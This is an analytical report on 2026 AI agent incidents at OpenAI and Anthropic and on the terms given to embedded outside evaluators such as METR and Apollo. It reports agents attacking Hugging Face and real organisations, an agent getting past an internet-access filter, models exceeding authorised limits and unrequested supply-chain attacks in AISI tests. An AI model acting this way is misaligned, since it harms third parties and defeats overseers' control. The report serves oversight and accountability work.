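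The public report came out on 26 August, too late to have caused any of these pauses. But OpenAI had received one private report from the investigators before 5 August and another before 15 August, so their findings could have influenced the August decisions. The incident itself is the simpler explanation, because OpenAI already knew that its agents had attacked another company and did not need the investigators' count of the agents' messages to see that its controls had failed.

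The investigators' effect on the evidence OpenAI gave them is easier to trace. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had assembled its datasets, and OpenAI invited them back to clarify the matter. When they said in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say this greatly improved the report.

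OpenAI's next pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The two accounts differ on the cause, but neither attributes the pause to an outside evaluation.

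On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Supporters of independent evaluation hope to influence decisions like this, but OpenAI reportedly based this one on its own results. Outsiders may have contributed indirectly by showing the company what to look for.

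### Do unusual test conditions explain the behaviour?

In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. It wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later backed away from the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

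The misconfiguration probably explains how the models could reach real computers. A model that thought it was in a simulation might also have had no reason to hold back. But that belief is a weaker defence when a model notices that something is out of bounds and continues anyway, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Impossible tasks put unusual pressure on those agents to cheat, so their behaviour is not good evidence of how OpenAI's models typically treat customers. However, customers also set impossible tasks by accident and misconfigure their systems.

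Britain's AISI has evidence from more controlled conditions. According to The Next Web, it reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks tamper with programs that other people will install, and the targets in these runs were outside the assigned task. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off.

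These rates do not measure how often the public version of Astra would misbehave, since that version has filters and most people do not ask it to hack anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside its specific settings. But if both models faced the same artificial setting, it is a poor explanation for why Astra's rate was more than four times as high as the other model's. That difference is a good reason to investigate how Astra behaves in ordinary work.

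Records of models' ordinary work could settle more of this dispute than another simulation, because they would show how often models exceed their instructions when nobody is testing them. For the most part, only the developers have these records, which is one of the best arguments for letting outside evaluators work inside the companies.

### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

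Amodei had already called for compulsory outside testing in June, so the essay changed what Anthropic offered to do more than it changed his known views. The summer's incidents gave both companies a reason to act. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise with the details of the Hugging Face attack, which had drawn public attention to the risk of catastrophe. Many of those details came from the investigators' report, published 17 days before the promise. The report may have added to the pressure, and it gave the companies a recent example of outsiders working on site and then publishing their findings.

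Rivalry probably helped too. Once Anthropic had made its offer, Altman would have found it awkward to refuse, and the promise committed OpenAI to little while the access remained undefined. Both companies also had investors to consider. Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and a reputable reviewer might reassure investors who had read about its models breaking into other organisations.

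On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems could do and whether those systems followed human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, so it cannot explain their promises. Its commitment to outside review is also weaker than theirs, because an auditor can assess a company's practices without working inside it or having anything like an employee's access.

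More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation, according to the Ukrainian news report *Контроль замість безпеки* from РБК-Україна.

### Who decides what becomes public

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be free to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, one of them said. Reuters had not yet published its story, so bad publicity about the terms probably does not explain the change.

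Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew could choose their own methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not ask to approve whole reports and only removed confidential information. Reuters saw one evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" broadly, such a clause could be almost as powerful as a veto.

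The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, since METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But evaluators may need some of the same secrets to judge a danger. For example, the details of how a company trains its models can show both why they perform well and whether training has taught them to hide their reasoning.

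Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. However, the company may share details of a model's architecture after an internal review if the question is important enough. To prevent leaks, the team keeps its work from METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

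METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

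Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside a large bank because outsiders know too little about its risks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and no law requires the company to keep METR there or act on its findings.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will probably test the company's monitoring systems too. Transluce will assess the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside models (interpretability), will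 help to monitor and correct training.

The table compares the terms. The last column describes OpenAI's general policy except where it names an organisation.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with a few categories closed | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and employees it has approved | What each task requires; for METR, records and saved versions of the model from one training run |
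| Duration | Press reports give no end date | Four months, with a team of six | Transluce's work continues into 2027 |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Yes, in two reports | Yes, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
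| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and METR can dispute them publicly | Yes, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Yes, if they are major |

OpenAI can keep the evidence behind an Apollo conclusion secret, in which case outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

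This right to report a refusal is useful because, if OpenAI is more likely to refuse to confirm damaging statements than harmless ones, a refusal is some evidence that the statement was damaging. But the reader still does not learn what the employee said.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees can show evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. This might well deter an employee with something damaging to report.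 In October METR had asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

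The access is deep in some areas. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which promises evaluators source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. An outsider with this material could learn more about one question than most employees know, but the agreements restrict an outsider's ability to follow unexpected leads into other parts of the company, as an employee can. The lack of industry standards may explain OpenAI's cautious start, but the critics are right about Altman's promise, because he knew there were no such standards when he made it.

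OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but notes that the announcement left out Altman's stronger pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to make the agreements, but the sentence ITPro quotes says only that the work supports the accord. California sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, but OpenAI had been negotiating with evaluators since at least early October.

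Goodfire fits the idea of an independent evaluator least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but the public will still learn more about OpenAI's safety from evaluators who write mainly for outsiders.

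Three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI before the company dismissed them also said they feared it was abandoning its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly, and argued that embedded auditing would fail if auditors came only to do a specific job.

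The dismissals alone do not show that OpenAI was punishing people for supporting outside scrutiny. Former employees may also hold a grudge. But readers can assess the complaint without trusting Korbak, because Apollo has published the restrictions on its access. Korbak's experience also deserves some weight, since few people have seen from inside OpenAI what outside investigators need.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps this agreement without seeing the withheld data, so its reports will be more convincing if they list every important request that OpenAI refused.

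### The first findings

METR and Redwood had already tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI during the summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed them.

In November METR published a more awkward result for Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Anthropic says this project is separate from its commitment to embedded evaluators and began well before it.

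METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. It was confident that growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI was doing more of the research. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that software can grade, and might be smaller in messier research work. Its team did not fully agree about the result.

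Their access also let the researchers compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. They concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. So METR told the public something that at least one senior person at the company already believed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, but Chan and Huamani report no decision to slow a project or change a release. Most of METR's data came from the weeks just before and after Amodei's call for a slower pace, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic later followed his advice.

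Anthropic redacted METR's more detailed estimates. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. That is a serious argument for hiding the method but a weaker one for hiding the size of the speed-up, although competitors might learn from a precise figure how much they could gain by copying Anthropic.

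None of the four agreements that OpenAI signed in November had led to a published finding by the end of that month. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027. Later that year, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its safety test results when deciding whether a model is ready for public release.
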